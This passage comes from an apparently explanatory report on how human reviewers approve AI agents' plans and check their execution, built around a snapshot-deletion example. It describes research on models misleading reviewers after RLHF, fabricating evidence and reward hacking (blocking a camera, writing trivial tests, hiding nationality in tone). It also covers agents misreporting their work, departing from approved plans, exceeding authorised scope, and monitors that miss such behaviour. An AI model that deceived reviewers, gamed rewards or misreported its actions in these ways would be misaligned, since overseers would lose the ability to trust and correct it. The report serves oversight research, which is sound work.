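People's reasons for accepting wrong answers are perhaps more useful than these percentages. Several said the agent's process looked sensible, and one wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A plan is an account of a process, so a reviewer who relies on this impression has little protection against a plausible plan that fails in its details. Another participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, which the other two summaries left out.

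For the third study, the researchers built the specification into a redesigned display. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the original display for four and the new one for four. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages reported in the paper.

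| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught no more errors with the new display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers instead of rejecting them. Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster and were more confident overall, but with so few people, the 95% intervals for accuracy, speed and overall confidence all include no effect. The interval for confidence in accepted wrong answers barely excludes it, running from 0.01 to 1.88 standard deviations. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as independent.

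The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand, following the agent's own account even where it was false. A requirement got a green tick if the agent had recorded it as met. The new display was easier to use than the old one, but it showed the same claims from the same source. One participant complained that "it just seems like it's 100% confident". On an approval screen, a link to the retention register would be more useful than a tick beside "retention checked".

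### Taking the description out of the proposer's hands

One way to reduce presentation effects is to fix the format of a plan before anybody knows what it will propose. The format can require counts as well as percentages, put permanent effects before savings and include a line for what the agent couldn't establish. In this format, the snapshot step would read:

"Delete 2,400 snapshots: 2,200 that have another copy, 135 that have no other copy and that the legal department has cleared, 50 that the retention register protects, and 15 that nobody has classified."

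With a fixed format, an agent can't give a percentage in place of the 50, and the reviewer can compare this plan with last month's line by line. The argument for the format rests on how these effects work, so a company would still have to test whether it improves decisions. The main risk is false reassurance, since the third study suggests that neatly completed requirements may make people more confident in a wrong answer.

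A restatement is a stronger check when someone other than the proposer writes it. For a plan to delete snapshots, a colleague could read the commands and the list of snapshots, but not the agent's description, and write one or two sentences on what would happen. If the agent wrote "remove redundant snapshots" and the colleague wrote "permanently delete 2,400 snapshots, 200 of which have no copy", a reviewer comparing the two would know to ask about those 200. This takes a second person's time, and the colleague may misread the commands or overlook the same things as the agent. Another AI model could write the restatement and save that time, but it might describe the deletion much as the agent did.

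The reviewer can also ask for the strongest case against the plan. For the snapshots, it might be: "We save $9,500 a month. If one of the 15 unclassified snapshots is a protected record, we break the law and cannot undo it." A similar technique in medicine has doctors explicitly rule out another diagnosis. The danger is that a good writer can make a case against anything, including a sound plan. A company that adopts the practice should check that the approval rate for sound plans hasn't fallen sharply.

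People can change their minds about a plan without judging it more accurately. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment on AI-written plans, people who had to identify an assumption changed their rating of the plan and draft more often than people given no prompt, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for individuals and tasks. The researchers caution that more frequent changes of opinion did not always go with more accurate judgements.

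### Making the reviewer think before approving

The best experimental support for slowing people down comes from Buçinca and colleagues. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI system gave advice that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, make their own choice, or wait 30 seconds.

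People in the three groups with obstacles relied less on wrong advice than people who saw the explanation immediately. They still followed some wrong advice when they would have done better alone. They rated the designs that reduced overreliance most the lowest, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more than others. Users might therefore dislike an approval screen built this way, and it might give the least help to those who need it most.

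Choosing an ingredient is much easier than planning a storage clean-up, so a reviewer can't always produce an independent answer first. None of the three designs asked people to write down their reasons, so the experiment is better evidence for forced deliberation in general than for written justifications.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, and that software show them questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also want the reviewer to be someone who doesn't benefit from approval. Careful wording won't do much to offset the incentive of an engineer who approves the storage plan and has a bonus tied to the cloud bill. Their position paper gathers evidence from other research and does not test the proposals.

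They argue that better explanations and records would not be enough, because people rarely examine each detail and an explanation can itself settle the reviewer's view. They accept that users may dislike systems that require more effort. Each written reason takes time, and a reviewer who has to write twenty a day will probably start copying the last one.

Written reasons would also let a colleague see what an approval was based on. If the reviewer writes "approved because 97.5% of the snapshots are redundant", the colleague can see that the decision rests on the agent's own phrase. If the reviewer writes "approved because legal has cleared all 200 uncopied snapshots", the colleague can confirm it. For high-stakes steps, a simple rule could be to require at least one reason that the reviewer did not get from the plan.

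### If no description is neutral

Somebody might object that none of this can work because every description selects and emphasises. The list of 2,200, 135, 50 and 15 looks impartial, but whoever wrote it decided that legal status mattered more than age, cost or which team owned the snapshots. Listing the permanent effects first also encourages caution. If every format influences the reviewer, then using the company's wording instead of the agent's only replaces one bias with another.

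No description of a plan is neutral, but a reviewer doesn't need a neutral one. The reviewer's decision only needs to stay the same when the plan is described in another accurate and equally informative way. A company can test this by giving different wordings to different reviewers. It can also compare two formats by how often reviewers approve bad plans and how often they approve sound ones. If reviewers using one format approve fewer bad plans and just as many sound ones, that format is better.

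It also matters who chooses what a plan emphasizes. The company has to weigh its legal duties against $9,500 a month, and a format that puts retention first records its decision openly, so the legal department can challenge it. When the agent picks the wording for each plan, nobody in the company has made that judgement, and the emphasis can change between plans without anyone noticing.

Making the same decision regardless of wording is not enough by itself, since a reviewer who approves every plan does this too. A single reviewer can't compare how two groups respond to different wordings, but they can restate the plan's most reassuring sentence in the opposite terms before deciding. For example, "97.5% are redundant" becomes "60 are not redundant", and the reviewer can then ask which 60.

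## Why a model's plans may come to persuade the reviewer

A persuasive phrase such as "97.5% are redundant" may get into a plan by accident, but three things can make such phrases more common than they would be by chance. Somebody may choose the plan from several drafts because it reads best. The developer may have trained the model on people's approval, which rewards anything that makes people approve. Or a model with aims of its own may deliberately misrepresent what it is going to do. The first two can happen without the model intending to persuade anyone, so a reviewer can't rule them out by establishing that the model means well.

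### Choosing the best of sixteen drafts

Suppose the storage company's software has the agent write 16 versions of the plan, predicts how highly the engineer would score each one, and shows the engineer only the version with the highest predicted score. A version's score is *Q* + *P*, where *Q* is its quality and *P* is what its presentation adds. Assume the versions are independent, *Q* and *P* are unrelated, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centered on zero, with standard deviations *q* and *p*.

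The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.77 on average, so the winner's score averages 1.77 × √(*q*² + *p*²). The share of this gain that comes from presentation is

*p*² / (*q*² + *p*²).

The table gives the results with *q* set to 1.

| How much presentation varies | Average gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0 |
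| As much as quality | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Twice as much as quality | 3.96 | 0.79 | 3.17 |

Half of the winner's gain in score comes from presentation when presentation and quality vary equally, and four fifths when presentation varies twice as much as quality. The winner is better than an average draft in every row, so choosing by score beats choosing at random. But in the last row, the gain in score is five times the improvement in quality that the company gets.

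Choosing the best of several drafts also leaves the engineer with little to decide. An engineer who approves any plan with an above-average score would approve half of all single drafts. If the software predicts those scores perfectly and submits the best of 16 drafts, the same engineer rejects the plan only when all 16 score below average, which happens once in 65,536 times. The approval rate is close to 100% because the software has already used the engineer's judgement to pick the plan.

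The result depends on the assumptions. Drafts from one model tend to resemble each other, which makes the gain smaller. Presentation's share of the gain stays the same for any number of drafts if persuasiveness is normally distributed, but it grows with the number of drafts if a few are far more persuasive than that distribution would produce. The result also assumes that the reviewer adds up quality and polish, which isn't true of a reviewer who rejects every plan that fails a check against the retention register.

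The assumption that matters most is that quality and presentation are unrelated. A warning that 200 snapshots have no other copy makes a plan better and also makes it look worse. If *r* is the correlation between quality and presentation, the average gain in quality becomes

1.77 × (*q*² + *rqp*) / √(*q*² + *p*² + 2*rqp*).

When presentation varies twice as much as quality and the correlation between them is below −0.5, the winning plan is on average worse than a draft picked at random. At a correlation of −0.7, it is worse by an average of 0.48 standard deviations.

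Rare omissions can become common in the same way. If an agent leaves the warning out of 10% of its drafts, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts lacks it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If a draft without the warning always wins, the engineer sees a plan without the warning about 81% of the time.

Selection can happen without special software. A user does it by asking for new plans until one looks right, and a company does it by comparing several agents and buying the one whose plans its staff approve most often.

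### Training a model on people's approval

Unlike selection among finished drafts, training changes what the model writes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. If raters overlook a certain kind of mistake, the reward model is unlikely to penalize it.

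One example is sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as agreeing with a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief. The measure is the average rate of agreement over prompts that imply something false. A request to "clear out the old snapshots nobody needs" is such a prompt, because the company needs sixty of them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on how training a model affects mistaken approval. People judged answers from small language models before and after RLHF. For reading questions, 35 evaluators saw a long passage and the model's argument for one of two answers, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned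 more for correct decisions and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but evaluators accepted more of their wrong answers. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers counted only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
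| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On the programming task, the evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. But some of its incorrect programs passed every test they wrote, and its code was harder to read. On the reading task, the trained model's invented evidence was more convincing. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often.

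Researchers disagree about how much of this result reflects ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the three settings, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. If they are right, Wen and colleagues' figures show how a badly built reward can affect reviewers, but can't be used to estimate the effect of normal training. Chandna and colleagues don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

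### What later experiments found

More recent work supports that general claim, mostly in settings where the reward for persuasion is explicit. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence, while a larger model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's only reward was the change in the juror's belief.

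With a juror who started at a 10% chance of conviction, training raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims, meaning claims about the evidence that had no basis in the fixed list, rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The smaller model fabricated evidence in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training against the stubborn one. A company that trains an agent on reviewers' approvals may therefore get more fabrication if the reviewers are hard to convince but don't check facts. Logical argument was also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward didn't distinguish it from fabrication.

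Some of the fabrications were apparently mistakes, because the models accepted them as accurate when the researchers later asked whether they were true. Models from later in training were worse at recognising the same fabrications. Wei and colleagues' juror was an AI model, so the experiment doesn't show how many of these claims a person would have believed.

Training can also change how firmly a model states claims it has no good grounds for. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports tests in which training on preferences left a model's reported beliefs almost unchanged but made its wording more committed. Among answers flagged as deceptive both before and after training, the share with high commitment rose from 5% to 40% on one set of questions and from 8% to 37% on another.

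*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that, before RLHF, a model made deceptive positive claims in 20.9% of cases where the truth was unknown and 11.8% of cases where it knew the truth was unfavourable. RLHF increased such claims in both cases, but significantly more where the truth was unknown. The truth is also unknown for the 15 unclassified snapshots in the storage plan, where a model might write "these are safe to delete" instead of the accurate "I could not find out".

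### Rewarding a step before its outcome is known

Rewarding an agent for results instead of approval would not solve the problem, because next month's bill would look equally good whether or not the protected records survived. Over several steps, the agent could also learn to influence how its results are measured.

An older idea is to make the agent follow a person's judgement of each action instead of pursuing an outcome. In 2014 Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which estimate how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, and take the action with the highest expected rating. Such an agent acts only on ideas that look good to both itself and the overseer. Christiano expected a careless overseer to get mediocre work from the agent, but not active hostility.

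An overseer may give a high rating to an action they don't understand, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find such an action. To prevent this, Christiano proposed that the overseer's approval also guide the agent's internal decisions, so that the agent would never set out to look for the overseer's errors. A critic could reply that this only moves the errors to the ratings of those internal decisions.

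Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method, whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that each action increases the total of present and future rewards. MONA counts only the reward for the current step,

*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is any immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate, made before the outcome is known, of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to take steps that pay off in the long run, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would.

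Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three small experiments. In one, a model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.

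In another experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

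The last experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

MONA therefore removes the incentive to prepare a trick in one step and be rewarded for it in a later one, even if nobody would notice the trick. This protection works only if approval is not based on outcomes. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model went on to decide, the coded signals returned.

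Farquhar and colleagues state that a MONA agent still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well. They also warn that exploitation within a single step can become more likely if the agent explains its action before the rating, which is more or less what a plan does. David Lindner, who helped develop the method, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward for an intermediate plan will often be zero because the plan hasn't yet achieved anything. In those cases, the plan's reward comes entirely from the overseer's approval.

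This is a serious limit for plan approval, because a reviewer who accepts a ten-step plan with one click makes a single judgement, and MONA does nothing about a plan that is approved because it reads well. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, which is another reason to decide separately on the snapshots that have no other copy.

A drawback of MONA is that it won't teach an agent an excellent strategy if no overseer can recognise its merit. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, because they think developers can usually detect and correct those systems' misbehaviour. They propose it for future systems whose strategies people can't understand.

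### How persuasive current models are

If training or selection favours persuasion, the effect depends partly on how persuasive models can be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or AI system trying to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in participants' ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

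| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

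The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

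Google DeepMind researchers measured manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India who made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some read information cards that favoured one option. Others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering their choices. In one version the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

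In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. More manipulation didn't reliably mean more influence. On policy, both versions changed people's views more often than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. On health, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen an existing preference than people who read the cards. Checking a plan for pushy language is therefore a weak test of whether it will sway the reviewer.

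Getting a plan approved differs from these tasks. The models in both studies had the goal of changing people's minds, whereas an agent drafting a storage plan is usually told only to cut the bill. A reviewer can also check a snapshot against a register, while political questions often have no correct answer to look up. Akbulut and colleagues' investment task is closer to plan approval, because participants could stake a small bonus on the strategy they had settled on after the conversation. More of them did so after talking to either version of the model than after reading the cards.

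The finding about volume probably applies best to agents' plans. The agent determines how long a plan is, and the plan files collected from GitHub were on average about as long as three of the AI systems' replies. Each extra claim takes the agent almost no effort to write, but the reviewer needs time to check it.

Persuasion also only needs to last until the reviewer approves the plan. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring in politics, where people have time to reconsider, but an engineer who approves deleting snapshots can't recover them by changing their mind a month later.

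### The stated plan and the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, sometimes called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can differ from the plan they show the reviewer. If the reasoning mentions the "legal hold" labels and the plan doesn't, a reviewer or monitoring program that reads the reasoning could find the omission.

Even the written reasoning isn't a full record of how the model reached its plan. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) defines chain-of-thought faithfulness as how accurately stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the output. In the loan experiment, the model's text still carried something hidden, although the monitor read all of it and found almost no mention of nationality. Pressure from the monitor may not have caused this, because in one run Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning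 nationality, and it still used tone instead.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in Astra's reasoning should therefore give that less weight, and give more to evidence from outside the model.

A model deliberately misrepresents its plan when it pursues an aim that the reviewer would reject and describes the plan so as to avoid rejection. *From Hallucination to Scheming* distinguishes this from misleading output that arises from training or statistical patterns, without any goal that benefits from the deception. Plans shaped by selection or training tend to mislead where reviewers in general judge poorly. A model that misled on purpose could also adapt to a particular reviewer and give honest plans whenever honesty served its aim, so a good record on routine plans would be poor evidence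 that an important plan was honest.

A method that detects one kind of misleading output may miss the other. Wen and colleagues tested a technique that checks a model's internal activity for signs of bad behaviour. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF. The dispute over the RLHF set-up applies to this comparison too. Still, a model that has only learned to write convincing answers may have no internal sign of an intention to deceive, because it has no such intention.

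### Reasons to expect honest plans

Some evidence suggests that current models usually disclose what they know. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six publicly available models, some trained on example answers and some further trained on preferences. The preference-trained models faked answers slightly less often, though the difference could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of eight models, the average rate of faking was 3.6% for those that reasoned before answering and 5.5% for those that didn't. These results count against the idea that training on approval always makes models more deceptive, although faking an answer is different from leaving a fact out of a plan.

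In 91% of its replies on policy, Gemini 3 Pro used none of the manipulative tactics that Akbulut and colleagues looked for, even with a hidden goal. Developers can also use further training to reduce deception in conversation, as *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) reports. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between persuasion and honesty by telling the model which tactics were acceptable, showing it clean examples and penalising misconduct. The result was comparable to that of GPT-5.5, a commercial model they had not trained for the task.

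An agent can also omit information from its plan without concealing anything, for example because it never opened the retention register. Grigorev lost his database even though his agent had announced the command that deleted it.

These are good reasons not to treat every omission as a lie, but they don't make an individual plan safe to approve. Even if an agent is fairly honest and includes the warning in 90% of its drafts, choosing the most attractive of 16 drafts can still hide the warning from the reviewer four times in five. The reviewer can check the 200 uncopied snapshots against the register without knowing which explanation is right, because the result is the same whether the agent was ignorant, rewarded for sounding confident, or dishonest.

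## Checking that the agent does what was approved

Suppose the company approves a corrected storage plan that deletes 2,340 snapshots and keeps the 60 that hold protected records. The next morning the agent runs the listing command again and gets 900 more snapshots, because an administrator has since given it access to a second data centre. All 900 are more than 180 days old and no server uses them, so they fit the plan's description, but nobody has compared them with the retention register. If the agent carries on, it will delete them too while still following the plan as written.

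### Why actions and plans come apart

An agent writes its plan before doing most of the work, so it will learn things the plan doesn't cover. A command may time out, or a colleague may already have removed one of the snapshots. An agent that could never depart from its plan would have to stop each time something like this happened.

Plans also leave choices open. Zhu and Cai point out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a command. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025) told an agent running on GPT-4o to subscribe to a content creator. A misleading question on the web page led the agent to treat consent to personalised advertising as part of subscribing, and it consented without asking the user. A plan that read "subscribe to the creator" would not have shown the reviewer this choice.

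A departure from the plan is harmless if the reviewer's reasons for approving the plan still hold afterwards. Retrying a command that timed out passes this test. Deleting the 900 snapshots fails it, because the reviewer approved the plan on the understanding that the legal department had cleared every uncopied snapshot on the list. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. Adding the single flag `--skip-trash` to a command makes the deletion permanent, while rewriting the entire script that moves the logs may change nothing the reviewer cares about.

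### Measuring the departure

Plan-execution divergence is the extent to which the actions an agent takes depart from the plan it stated. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured it in 5,851 sessions that developers had recorded while using coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls, each of which is a single action such as reading a file or running a command. The researchers sorted both planned steps and logged actions into six types, including reading, writing and running commands. If *P* is the sequence of planned steps and *L* the log, the divergence is

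Div(*P*, *L*) = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|,

where |*P*| is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order. Other steps may come in between.

One version of the snapshot step has four parts: list the snapshots (read), save the list (write), delete the snapshots (run), and check that the protected records still open (read). The agent might list the snapshots, read a help page, save the list, delete the snapshots and stop.

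- Plan: read, write, run, read
- Log: read, read, write, run

The longest common subsequence is "read, write, run", so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. All of this comes from the missing check, since the extra reading does not add to the divergence.

In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, average divergence was 0.357, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps. These figures don't show how often agents disobey approved plans, because many of the "plans" were passing remarks, such as "I'll read the config", that may not have been approved. A language model extracted the plans from the agents' prose, and in a hand check 33 of the 171 steps it listed were not in the text, which probably inflates divergence. But many steps could also match by accident, which would lower divergence, because the typical plan had six steps, the typical log had 59 actions,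 and there were only six types of action.

The measure also doesn't account for what the agent acted on. An agent that completes all four parts of the snapshot step in order scores zero whether it deletes 2,340 snapshots or 3,240.

Divergence did not predict whether developers later changed or removed the agent's code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). This fits the view that many departures are harmless, though some developers may not have noticed the harmful ones. Either way, investigating only the sessions with the highest divergence would probably be a poor way for a company to find harmful departures.

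### What the agent's own report leaves out

When a run ends, the developer usually reads the agent's report on its work. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, this report referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it tried to reconstruct the types of action in the log.

The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. With the typical four claims and 59 actions, a report could cover no more than 7% of the actions. "I deleted the snapshots on the list" counts as one action even if it accurately summarises hundreds. The individual cases are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed only searches through the test files. Another claimed to have sent its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its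 log contained no such command.

The researchers also tested whether agents' reports describe the plan instead of the work. For each report, they calculated how much of its sequence of actions appeared in the plan and subtracted how much appeared in the log, so a positive score means the report is closer to the plan. The median score was zero, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). When agents departed furthest, their reports typically resembled the plan more than the log. An agent that skipped the final check on the protected records might therefore still report that it had listed, deleted and verified.

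Some of this trend comes from how the score is calculated. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, anything its report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the score can't be positive. Higher scores become possible as the agent diverges further from the plan. The definition doesn't require scores to be positive at high divergence, so the effect is probably real, but the correlation probably exaggerates it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't claim that agents intend to mislead anyone, and their data can't explain the pattern.

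To estimate how many claims were unsupported, the researchers used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When they checked 99 of its verdicts by hand, the model agreed with the human coder only 56% of the time, and its agreement score was 0.185, not far above chance. The model found support in the log for 67% of these claims, while the human coder found support for 36%. Because of this disagreement, the researchers draw no conclusions from their estimate that 35.3% of claims lacked support, and they regard it as a lower bound. A company that asks an AI model to check an agent's report against the log may get equally lenient answers.

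### Whether agents follow a plan they are given

The developers' sessions show how agents depart from their own plans. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that gave agents a plan and varied its contents. The plan was part of the agent's standing instructions. The agent didn't write it, and no user approved it. The researchers ran SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The main tests used 497 real software bugs, and the whole study covered 21,120 runs.

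The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers compared it with seven alternatives.

| Plan setting | Effect on the number of bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fell for all four models, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| No reproduction phase | Fell for all four |
| No validation phase | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
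| Existing tests added at the start and end | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for the DeepSeek models |
| Summary of changes added at the end | Hardly changed, except for a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 rose from 191 to 196; GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small fell |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose across the models |

DeepSeek-R1's results reveal little about planning, because in several settings it kept producing tool calls that the software couldn't read.

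Liu and colleagues scored compliance as the cube root of the product of three numbers: the share of planned phases the agent carried out, the share it carried out in the right order, and a number that falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that goes straight from finding the code to patching it, with no tests, scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.63 overall. When the researchers repeated the plan every five steps, average compliance on the bugs the agents fixed ranged from 0.71 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.92 for Devstral-small.

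The models followed patterns learned in training. Devstral-small usually reproduced the bug before patching it, even when the plan put the patch first. A reviewer who edits a plan therefore can't assume that the edit will change how the agent works.

Agents that followed the plan more closely did not always do better work. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan significantly more closely in successful runs than in failed ones, but the other two models did not. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy bugs and follow the plan more closely on hard ones. Each model fixed 11 to 34 bugs only when it had no plan, although just 4 to 16 of these remained after the researchers accounted for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the agent had written a test as instructed, got the test wrong and then kept trying to pass it. The models may also have memorised some of the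 solutions.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan loses influence as file contents and error messages accumulate during a run, which would explain why repeating it helped. A company could repeat the most important limit, such as "delete only the snapshots on the approved list", throughout a long task, but the agent may still not follow it. The models tested were small or older, and newer ones may follow plans more closely.

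### Choices that the agent doesn't bring to the user

A full log helps only if somebody can find the important decisions in it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a benchmark for AI monitors that look for these decisions. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to a choice the agent had made. The researchers cut each record just before the objection and asked eight models which decision the agent should have brought to the user. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

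The best monitor scored only 0.52 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answer. In every failure the researchers examined, across three monitors, the input had included the relevant events, so a more complete record would not have helped.

In another test, three monitors had to identify whether each of 100 sessions contained a decision that the user should hear about, and half of the sessions did. The table shows the monitors' results with the raw record and with software that groups the evidence by activity.

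| Monitor | Detected, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Detected, grouped evidence | False alarms, grouped evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna found nearly every important decision, but it did so by raising an alert almost every time. GLM-5.3 with grouped evidence was much more selective but missed nearly half of these decisions. The benchmark doesn't show how often agents fail to disclose such decisions, because its sessions were chosen to contain one.

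In one of their case studies, an agent was comparing a new search method with saved results from an older one. A permission error stopped it from running the tests in parallel, so it ran them one after another. This adjustment was reasonable, but the replacement code handled random numbers differently, which made the comparison unfair. The agent disclosed the switch but reported that the settings and random seed were unchanged. In a second run, the researchers added software that triggers a review after events such as a tool failure. This time the agent found the problem, told the user and repeated the test correctly. The researchers ran each version only once, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't show how reliably it works.

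### Naming the changes that need fresh approval

A reviewer can decide some of these questions in advance by listing in the approval the conditions that should make the agent stop for human input. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that normally run on their own but stop for a person when an action involves sensitive data, can't be undone or has a confidence level below a set threshold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity.

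Something other than the agent should also watch for triggers for a new review, because an agent that doesn't detect that it has left the plan won't request one. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which the software coordinating the agent can also call for a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting costs. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI held back the model after tests in which it tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back.

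For the storage plan, the list might look like this:

| What happens during the run | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| A command times out | Retries it and continues |
| Somebody has already deleted a snapshot on the list | Skips it and continues |
| A snapshot fits the description but is not on the list | Leaves it alone and asks |
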